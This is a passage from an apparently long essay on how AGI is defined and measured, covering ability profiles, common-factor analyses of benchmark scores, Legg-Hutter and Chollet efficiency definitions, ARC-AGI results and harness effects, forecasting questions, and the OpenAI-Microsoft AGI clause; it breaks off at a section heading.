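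These figures are less reliable than they look. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because it scored 0 for storage, but Fourati reports 16. The formula doesn't work with zeros when *p* is negative, so he replaces them with one millionth. If he had chosen a number a million times smaller, the geometric mean would have been about 4. The 24 depends partly on the same arbitrary choice. Fourati also argues that 24 is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, but there is no particular reason for percentages from two such different tests to agree.

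His measure does show where improvement would matter most. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 30, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system by its worst result within each family of abilities, such as memory or social interaction, and requires it to pass a threshold in every family instead of calculating a total. One bad test can therefore keep a system from reaching a level. The level that the paper labels AGI also requires sustained self-improvement, which would exclude all humans.

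Adding scores together may be a mistake. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that putting law and mathematics on the same scale doesn't make an improvement of 0.05 mean the same in both. Whether a strength can make up for a weakness is a separate question, and so is whether the total predicts anything outside the tests. Weighting the abilities equally doesn't answer either question or make the improvements comparable.

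Strict rules give awkward results when applied to people. Fourati holds that an AI that fails completely at perception or long-term memory can't be general. But a blind person would score almost nothing for visual processing, and nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. Memory is a harder case. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories. He could still hold a conversation and did well on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. It seems wrong to say either that he had no general intelligence or that he could have learned a new job. A single number can't show both what he could still do and what he had lost, which is a good reason to prefer the profile.

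### Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a common factor, the single combination of scores that best captures the differences between people. In humans it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. If machines had a similar factor, we could use a few tests to predict roughly how a system would do on the rest.

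Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a common factor in the published scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 pairs of the eight benchmarks with enough data were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. On a set of five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the common factor accounted for 90% of the variation between 19 models, so by this measure AI seems more "general" than people.

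However, this correlation partly comes from mixing old and new models. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Models' scores on different tests correlate in the same way because later models are better than early ones at all kinds of tasks. Krakauer adds that the models learned from overlapping data and that developers work to improve their scores on known benchmarks, neither of which applies to people taking an IQ test.

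He therefore also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variation due to the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The decline coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A second factor seems to have appeared, separating skill at long reasoning from breadth of recall. But the last figure comes from four models, and Krakauer accepts that this is too few to confirm it. The decline is only a plausible hint that AI abilities are becoming more specialised.

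Even a very strong common factor would not account for the main gap, which is lasting memory. Krakauer's benchmarks are nearly all written tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, and none measures lasting memory. If GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for storage, there is no difference in storage for a common factor to explain. High scores on other abilities did not predict that zero, so for now each ability has to be tested separately.

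### Do human tests work on machines?

A test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. Raven's puzzles measure reasoning in people because nearly everyone who takes them can see the pictures clearly. For leading AI models, the picture version largely tests vision. Khoja and Hiscott report that these models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the same puzzles as text. They also describe an engineer who made models do much worse on some visual logic puzzles by enlarging them without changing the logic.

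Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection. They agree that reasoning tests may not predict an AI's other abilities as well as they predict a person's, so they give every ability the same weight and test each one directly. They also test induction with both words and pictures, and recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised the answers.

This is a good reply about the weights and the format, but it doesn't fully justify the list of abilities. The theory behind the list comes from differences between people, so it can easily miss things that all healthy adults can do. Intelligence tests for adults leave out object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, because every adult would pass. Yet *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) profiled several AI systems, including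 two Gemini 3 models, and found that object permanence and planning actions were among their weakest abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly cover such gaps by asking models whether events in a video are physically possible.

The list may also include abilities that machines don't need, since Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems. They note that these systems also have abilities people lack, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects practical work. Until that is shown, a profile is better evidence of whether a machine resembles a human mind than of whether it could do a job well.

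### The profile of a board member

The ten abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list divide fairly neatly between the versions of the board-meeting system. The table uses GPT-5's scores out of ten, and each row includes the abilities in the rows above it.

| Version | Abilities it adds | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, retrieval, vision (for charts) | 6.9 | 4 |
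| Participant | Hearing and speech, speed | 6.3 | 3 |
| Continuing member | Long-term memory storage | 5.7 | 0 |

The averages decline gently, but the lowest score drops to zero when the system has to stay for a year. The table slightly underrates the AI that reads board papers, because GPT-5 lost many of its points for working memory and vision on things such an AI never does, such as remembering sounds or finding its way around a room. Its more relevant weakness was retrieval, where it got no points for avoiding invented facts. Inventing facts would be a serious fault in comments on a company's accounts.

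The participant also needs social understanding, but the evidence on this conflicts. *Using profiles of cognitive capability* found that social cognition was among the strongest abilities of the systems it tested, whereas the AI board in the experiment with human boards was weakest at relationships. Both findings could be true, because answering questions about what people think is easier than earning their trust. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of social cognition, attention, learning and metacognition. A participant needs all four to follow an argument and recognise when it has nothing useful to add.

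Burnell and colleagues distinguish several kinds of lasting memory, and the continuing member would use most of them. To follow up the chief executive's promise about the new plant, it needs episodic memory to recall who made the promise and when, and prospective memory to raise the matter without a reminder. It also has to discard the old opening date if the board has since agreed to a new one. Trusting the executive less after a broken promise requires learning, which Burnell and colleagues treat as a separate faculty, because a system could remember every broken promise without becoming less likely to believe the next one.

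A board that meets eight times a year and receives 300 pages of papers each time gets 2,400 pages a year, far less than an ordinary employee sees. A system with good notes and room for long documents could probably recall most of what mattered, so the lack of true storage might hurt a board member less than almost any other worker. The system would still not be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, even if the other directors valued it highly.

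## Definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns

An ability profile records what a system can do when tested, but not how much training it needed. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this leaves out what matters most. If developers know a task in advance, they can give a system almost any level of skill at it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score may then reflect the developers' resources more than the system's intelligence. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

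Tests for people have a similar problem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) points out that ordinary IQ tests are static, meaning they check what someone can do now, so they can underrate a quick learner who had little schooling. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each one. Such tests are expensive and open to bias when a person runs them, but a computer can run them when the test-taker is a machine.

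Time matters too, because someone who solves a hard problem immediately may have seen it before, and someone who solves it after years may have tried every possible answer. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

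Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be a program or a person.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, that responds to the agent's actions and sends it rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
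- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about 1,000 times as much as one that takes 20. This rewards agents that try simple explanations first. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards and mostly repeats them would score higher.

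Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To prove that a program is the shortest description of an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running whenever you check and might still produce the right answer, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests getting round this by weighting environments with the "Speed Prior", which also takes computing time into account. Legg and Hutter accept that any practical test can only sample the environments.

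The formula also gives practically no weight to board work at a real company, because the company, with its staff, customers and competitors, would take an enormous program to describe. A system could be useless at all such work and its score would barely fall. Legg and Hutter could plausibly reply that an agent with a very high score would probably learn board work anyway, but the formula is still a poor guide to systems that are good at some complex things and bad at others, as all current ones are.

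### Skill divided by what it cost

Universal intelligence penalises slow learning, because an agent loses rewards while it explores. But it doesn't penalise an agent for knowledge that its developers put in beforehand. Chollet's definition does. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. In simplified form, the score for each task is:

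skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the system could not have got from its training. If the task only repeats the training examples, the generalisation difficulty and the score are both zero. Suppose two systems comment equally well on the same unfamiliar company, and the generalisation difficulty is the same for both. If one needed 100 times as much prior knowledge and experience as the other, it gets a hundredth of the other's score.

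Chollet's full version also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Υ, it cannot be calculated. As a practical alternative, he created the ARC-AGI benchmark, which gives everyone roughly the same starting point. Its tasks use only "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist, basic geometry and simple physics. They avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols.

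### Three versions of ARC-AGI

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2020 the best competition entry solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, language models made little progress for years, however much text they were trained on. Scores rose once developers let models adapt to each task, either by reasoning at length or by training briefly on its examples. An entry that trained on each task's examples reached 53.5% in 2024.

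In 2025, ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, or rules that depend on context. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported a best competition score of 24% for 2025. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing a few keys and sometimes by clicking. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

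| Version | Typical time for a person | Early top score | Top score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 30 seconds | 20% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 5 minutes | 24% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 7 minutes | 0.5% | 100% |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The early scores for the first two versions are from competitions, which limit computing power, so the table exaggerates the improvement somewhat. For ARC-AGI-3, the early score is from Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring of the leading models at launch.

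ARC-AGI-3 is the only version whose score directly measures efficiency. The basic score for a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the AI's number, squared. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it, so a typical person may not be able to solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

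In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that preserved its reasoning. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so the comparison is with the more successful players.

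### Can training buy an ARC score?

Keeping the test tasks private stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar tasks. The developer can have a model invent thousands of puzzles in the same style and solve them, then check the solutions by computer and train the model on the successful reasoning. After a few million such puzzles, very little in the real test would be new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of its test, perhaps by accident. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

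ARC-AGI-3's private games differ more from the public ones, partly for this reason. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence that practice still helps. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a conventional game before making a move, yet did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, while ARC Prize credits better reasoning, and both could be right.

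A larger problem is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only what a player does inside the game. It ignores the text that a model learned from beforehand, which Chollet's definition would include in the denominator. Faisal mentions a tiny model that learned from scratch and scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. By Chollet's definition, it might be more intelligent than a frontier model that scored 95%. ARC-AGI-3's score also ignores the cost of computing. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The result is therefore good evidence that Astra learns from few actions, but it doesn't show that Astra learns cheaply or from little prior knowledge.

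### Why one model has two scores

With the standard harness, the model has to write down anything it needs to remember for its next move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning-effort setting, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. The information Astra could keep between moves seems to have affected its scores much more than how long it thought about each move.

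OpenAI found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, so the lower score was partly a result of how the software handled the model's memory.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the opposite lesson in its headline. The harness accounts for the difference between Astra's two scores, but it can't account for the whole 99.9%, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, on games easier than the private ones. Astra needed both better memory between moves and the ability to work out the rules.

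Whether a harness should count depends on what people have put into it. One harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Its designers had supplied a strategy that happened to fit the first game, so some of the intelligence was theirs. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This rule is sensible because a memory that works for any task is part of the system, as a notebook is part of how a director works, while a list of tips for one company is help from somebody else.

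Newer models still score much lower with the standard harness. Faisal reports these scores from the ARC Prize results of 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's own list gives Fable 5.2 a score of 97.72%, presumably with an adapter. A different model scores best on each measure. A company choosing a system for board meetings should look at the second column, because it would buy the model together with its memory. The first column is more useful for comparing how well models decide what to write down. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to solve the games under the standard conditions.

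### Why a full score would not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small sample of those skills. Its games follow fixed rules, have a clear way to win and respond immediately to every move. Real work often has none of these features. A low score is therefore better evidence against AGI than a high score is for it, and ARC Prize said so before any model came close to a high score.

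Each time models master a version of the test, the foundation builds a harder one, and it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Critics could reasonably complain that the target keeps moving, but the definition hasn't changed, and "any skill a human can" was always broader than a set of puzzles. The more serious difficulty is that no finite series of tests can cover every skill, so tests can clearly show that a system fails this definition but never quite that it meets it. Invention may also be a strange requirement if most people rarely invent anything.

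### What a new director learns

A new director with 30 years of business experience still spends months learning how the company works. She finds out that the sales director's forecasts are always a fifth too high, that the chair dislikes surprises, and that one factory causes most of the trouble. Little of this is in the board papers. She also gets far less feedback than a player of ARC-AGI-3. Meetings are infrequent, the results of a decision can take years to appear, and nobody can go back and try a different decision.

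This kind of learning is difficult for current AI. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models work best where they already have plenty of knowledge and where a computer can check their answers exactly. Models already have plenty of knowledge relevant to board work, but a computer can rarely check the answers exactly.

Today's systems can carry information from one meeting to the next in four main ways:

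| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The harness puts earlier material into the model's input | Space runs out, and summaries lose detail |
| Notes | The model writes down what it thinks will matter | It can't know in March what will matter in October |
| Retrieval | The model searches an archive | It has to realise that there is something to look for |
| Further training | Developers adjust the model's numerical parameters | It is slow, and new training can damage old skills |

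All four methods have helped on ARC-AGI. Astra's adapter manages its context, and its notes reduce each game to a shorthand of objects, rules and plans. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the 2026 prize for best paper with a form of retrieval that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code. The 2024 entry that scored 53.5% used further training. But these methods only had to work for the length of a puzzle or a game, which is much shorter than a year on a board.

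### Do notes count as learning?

One side of this argument holds that learning must change the learner. The first three methods leave the model's parameters unchanged, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero for long-term memory storage. A model with fixed parameters has to read its notes afresh every time, as if a predecessor had written them. If it tends to trust confident executives too much, it will still have that tendency at the December meeting, however many disappointments the notes record. Many skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to write down.

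The other side cares about what the whole system can do. Astra starts an ARC game without knowing the rules and finishes it by using them, and it would be odd to deny that the system learned them just because its parameters didn't change. Chollet's definition also counts the skill gained, wherever the system stores it. A note to cut the sales director's forecasts by a fifth would improve the system's advice as much as changing its parameters would.

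The second view is more convincing as a matter of definition, but it doesn't settle whether notes are good enough. Astra's lower score with only its own notes suggests that the notes leave out something useful even within a single game, and over a year they could leave out much more. A fair test is whether the system improves on questions that its notes don't directly answer. If an executive's broken promises about a factory also made the system more careful about that executive's promises on hiring, it would have learned something more general than the facts in its notes.

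### One meeting or a year

One good meeting can show that a system is skilled but not that it can learn, because it may have arrived with everything it needed. Improvement over a year at an unfamiliar company would be much better evidence of learning. A system that reads board papers or takes part in meetings can provide that evidence only if it is also a continuing member, whether or not it has a vote.

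The system might improve over a year for reasons other than learning. The vendor might replace the underlying model in June with a better one, or the company's affairs might become easier to predict. In December, the testers can run a check that would be impossible with a person: start a fresh copy of the same system, give it the board papers without the notes or history, and see how much worse it does.

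Suppose both copies make forecasts, scored by the average squared error described earlier, where lower is better. The system scored 0.20 in January and 0.12 in December. If the fresh copy scores 0.19 in December, most of the improvement came from experience, but if it scores 0.13, nearly all of it came from a better model or easier questions. Giving a second fresh copy the full archive of papers, but none of the system's own notes, would show whether the system learned anything from attending the meetings that it couldn't have learned from the documents. The testers should also compare the system's improvement with that of a new human director, since the definition requires human efficiency.

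No AI has publicly passed a test like this on a real board. By the learning-efficiency definition, current systems have shown that they can learn small, orderly environments in as few actions as people need, but they have not shown that they can learn a job.

### Would the board care how it learned?

A chair who gets excellent advice has little reason to ask how many board packs the system read in training, just as patients don't prefer a surgeon who qualified after fewer operations. Legg and Hutter's formula partly supports this focus on results, since it places no limits on how an agent works internally. Counting prior knowledge may also be unfair to machines, because humans inherit the results of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how to measure that inheritance for the denominator of Chollet's formula.

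This objection is right for a board that wants good advice next month, because the board is paying for outcomes, and a system with enormous experience may well give better advice than a quick learner with none. But past outcomes predict future ones only while the future resembles the past. If a new law bans the company's main product, or a merger doubles its size, the board's decisions matter most just when old board packs are less useful and the ability to learn from a few weeks of confusing evidence is more valuable.

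Frequent retraining could weaken this reply. A vendor that updated its model every month could keep it informed about new laws without the model learning anything on the job. The vendor would have much more trouble keeping the model informed about a single company, because the most important facts, such as which executive is hiding a problem, may never reach the vendor.

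## Definitions that must yield a verdict: forecasts, contracts and laws

Researchers can argue for years about whether a file of notes counts as learning, but forecasters, business partners and courts need an answer because points, money or liberty depend on it. Besides describing AGI, a definition written for them must name a judge, limit the evidence the judge may use, establish which date counts as AGI's arrival, and attach consequences to the verdict.

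These additions affect what the definition measures. Its writers tend to prefer conditions that are easy to check over ones that matter more, and anyone who gains from a particular verdict will look for the easiest way to get it.

### Two forecasting questions

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events and earn points for accuracy. Every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle it. Its two main questions about AGI each require a single system to meet four conditions:

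| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what an ambiguous word refers to | Average 90% on exam questions from 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
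| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learning or action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |

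Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of the weaker question. It describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, but one requires a 75th percentile score on the SAT, which three quarters of the students who take it do not reach. The site later weakened the claim by changing the title to "weakly general AI", but did not make the test harder.

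Both questions exclude a bundle of separate programs. The system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or to report its progress during the video game. This is a sensible rule, but it leaves some doubt about whether a product that sends each request to one of several models would qualify.

The two questions also give their judges different powers. On the weaker one, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote only if people dispute whether a system qualifies. On the stronger one, according to a copy on the play-money prediction market Manifold, their vote is one of three ways the question can resolve to yes. The others are a direct demonstration and a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. A company could not settle either question just by announcing AGI, because it would have to vouch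 for each of the four conditions.

Current models can probably do everything in the weaker column, but this is hard to prove. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and leading developers train on enormous collections of text whose contents they rarely publish. The Loebner competition no longer runs. The criteria date from 2020, when people expected a system to come with a short list of its training sources. A model could now fail to qualify because its training data contains too many SAT exams, or because nobody has tested it on a game from 1984.

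The published forecasts are older than GPT-6 Astra. In late October 2025, the estimate for the current form of the weaker question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was 17 October 2027. Longterm Wiki's copy of the stronger question from 15 March 2026 gives an estimate of September 2032, with forecasts from about 1,800 people.

### How joined conditions delay the date

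Suppose AI has an 80% chance of meeting each of four conditions by 2030, and the conditions are independent. The chance that it meets all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so a forecaster who thinks each condition is likely to be met should still bet against AI meeting all of them.

The chance that all the conditions are met depends on how closely they are related. It is 80% if one advance would satisfy all of them, and 20% if no two could ever fail together. Language models tend to improve at many written tasks at once, so for those tasks the chance is probably closer to 80% than to 20%.

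Requiring every condition to be met can delay the forecast by several years. If AI is equally likely to meet each of four conditions at any time in the next ten years, independently of the others, each condition reaches even odds after five years. Meeting all four reaches even odds only when each has a probability of about 84%, which takes 8.4 years. The forecast for "AGI" is therefore more than three years later, although the forecast for each task is unchanged.

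In practice, one condition often determines the date. Three of the stronger question's conditions involve only conversation, exam answers and code, while the fourth requires a robot to work with glue and very small parts. The estimate of September 2032 may therefore be largely a forecast about robotic hands, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the date when AI will match people at desk work. A system could be superb at board meetings without bringing the question any closer to a yes.

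A list of conditions can also be too easy to meet. On Manifold, somebody opened a market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, because a rigid model that couldn't create new capabilities for itself might still meet all the criteria. The market put the chance of such a false positive at 76%, but only seven people had traded in it, so the number means little. The market's creator will settle it by looking at the system that meets the criteria and deciding whether he feels comfortable calling it AGI. Checking whether the precise criteria worked therefore depends on the kind of personal judgement they are supposed to replace.

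### Tasks in 2047, occupations in 2116

Wording can change a forecast even when two questions are nearly the same. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another group when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116.

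An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about feasibility. Perhaps "task" makes people think of a well-defined exercise, while "occupation" makes them think of a whole job, such as a surgeon's or a priest's, including the parts that nobody writes down.

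Both forecasts are now outdated. The same question about tasks had produced a date of 2060 only a year earlier, and the researchers answered before nearly all the systems now under debate existed. But the 69-year gap between the two dates is still a good reason to check exactly what was asked before comparing AGI forecasts.

### Thresholds based on whom a company would fire

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", mostly forecasts several narrower thresholds instead of a single date for AGI. Two of them involve a company's choice between people and AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder by whether the leading AI company would let its human software engineers go if it had to give up either them or AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the equivalent for research. A company with this AI would rather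 fire all its human researchers than keep a team of the world's best researchers who had no AI.

The human team in this comparison works without AI. A company that would rather lose its researchers than its AI could therefore reach the threshold and still want to keep the researchers, because people working with AI might be better than either alone. For a board, the equivalent question is whether shareholders would rather give up all their human directors than all the AI that the board uses.

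In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), all the forecasters expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of that speed-up by that date. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, put the threshold between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

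They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. But they describe this threshold both as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. A system could meet one description without meeting the other. A cheap system as good as an ordinary accountant could automate accounting without beating the best accountants, while a system that beat every expert at 98% of tasks might fail at the 2% that keep people in their jobs. The gap between the two dates may be small if progress is as fast as they expect, but it would matter to anyone who had bet on when the threshold would be met.

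Specific thresholds are easier to argue about than "AGI" because two people can picture the same event. They are not necessarily easier to observe, since no company will fire its engineers as an experiment. In August the forecasters partly stopped using METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, because it was unclear which horizon, if any, would be long enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, which companies can measure but may exaggerate.

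### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft's commercial rights under its contract with OpenAI once depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, because OpenAI wanted to stop a single investor from controlling something so powerful. OpenAI's Charter publicly defined AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI later explained that its board would determine when it had reached AGI.

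Under these terms, OpenAI's directors would have had to decide what "most" meant, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. They also had an interest in deciding that AGI had been reached, since that would free their company's best technology from the licence. Microsoft had good reason to dispute such a decision, and its lawyers would have found many grounds in the Charter's wording.

A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this judgement with a number. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison cites the documents through TechCrunch's summary.

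The new test relies on a forecast, although it looks more objective because accountants can measure profit. Its wording concerns the *ability* to generate that much, so somebody would have had to prove that the systems could earn it, and settle over what period and at what prices. If three competitors released equally good models, the profits could disappear while the intelligence stayed the same. A narrow product can also be very profitable. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising.

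The $100 billion threshold is hopeless as a definition of general intelligence, but it was a reasonable contract term. The investors wanted their return before the licence ended, and a threshold equal to that return protects them whatever AGI turns out to be. Quoting the figure as OpenAI's theory of intelligence is a mistake.

The companies changed the procedure again on 28 October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, but OpenAI's declaration would no longer be enough by itself. The announcement did not name the panel's members or publish the definition they would apply.

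The new agreement also reduced what depended on the verdict:

| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to selling access to its models on Microsoft's cloud | AGI |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first |
| Use of models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |

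A fixed date makes the definition less important. If the panel had taken until 2031 to agree, the dispute over research methods would already have been pointless. The change in the last row removed almost all of the clause's original purpose, because Microsoft could now use models built after AGI.

The companies went further on 27 April 2026. Under the terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The partnership no longer requires anyone to prove anything about AGI. The announcement does not mention the AGI clause, but Willison and The Verge both concluded that it no longer applied.

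OpenAI released Astra just over four months later and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Under the October terms, that suggestion could have led to a formal declaration, a panel and a dispute over revenue. By September it had no such consequences, so OpenAI could use the term much more freely. Two well-advised companies with a strong interest in the answer had tried three ways of deciding when AGI arrives, then agreed terms that no longer depended on it.

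### A court that did not have to decide

Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, asked a court to decide the same question in February 2024. His first complaint against the company sought a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. GPT-4 could not reliably do long arithmetic, but the request had some basis because the contract gave the term legal force, and a judge would have had to decide what it meant. Musk withdrew that case and later sued in federal court.

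*Musk v. OpenAI* went to trial in 2026, and the verdict depended on whether Musk had brought his claims soon enough, so the witnesses' sworn statements about AGI set no legal standard. A witness can explain what the founders meant by the term, which may help to show what they promised each other, but this doesn't establish that a particular machine qualifies. Courts generally decide no more than they need to, and it is far easier to establish that a claim was brought too late than that a machine has general intelligence.

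### Banning something that does not yet exist

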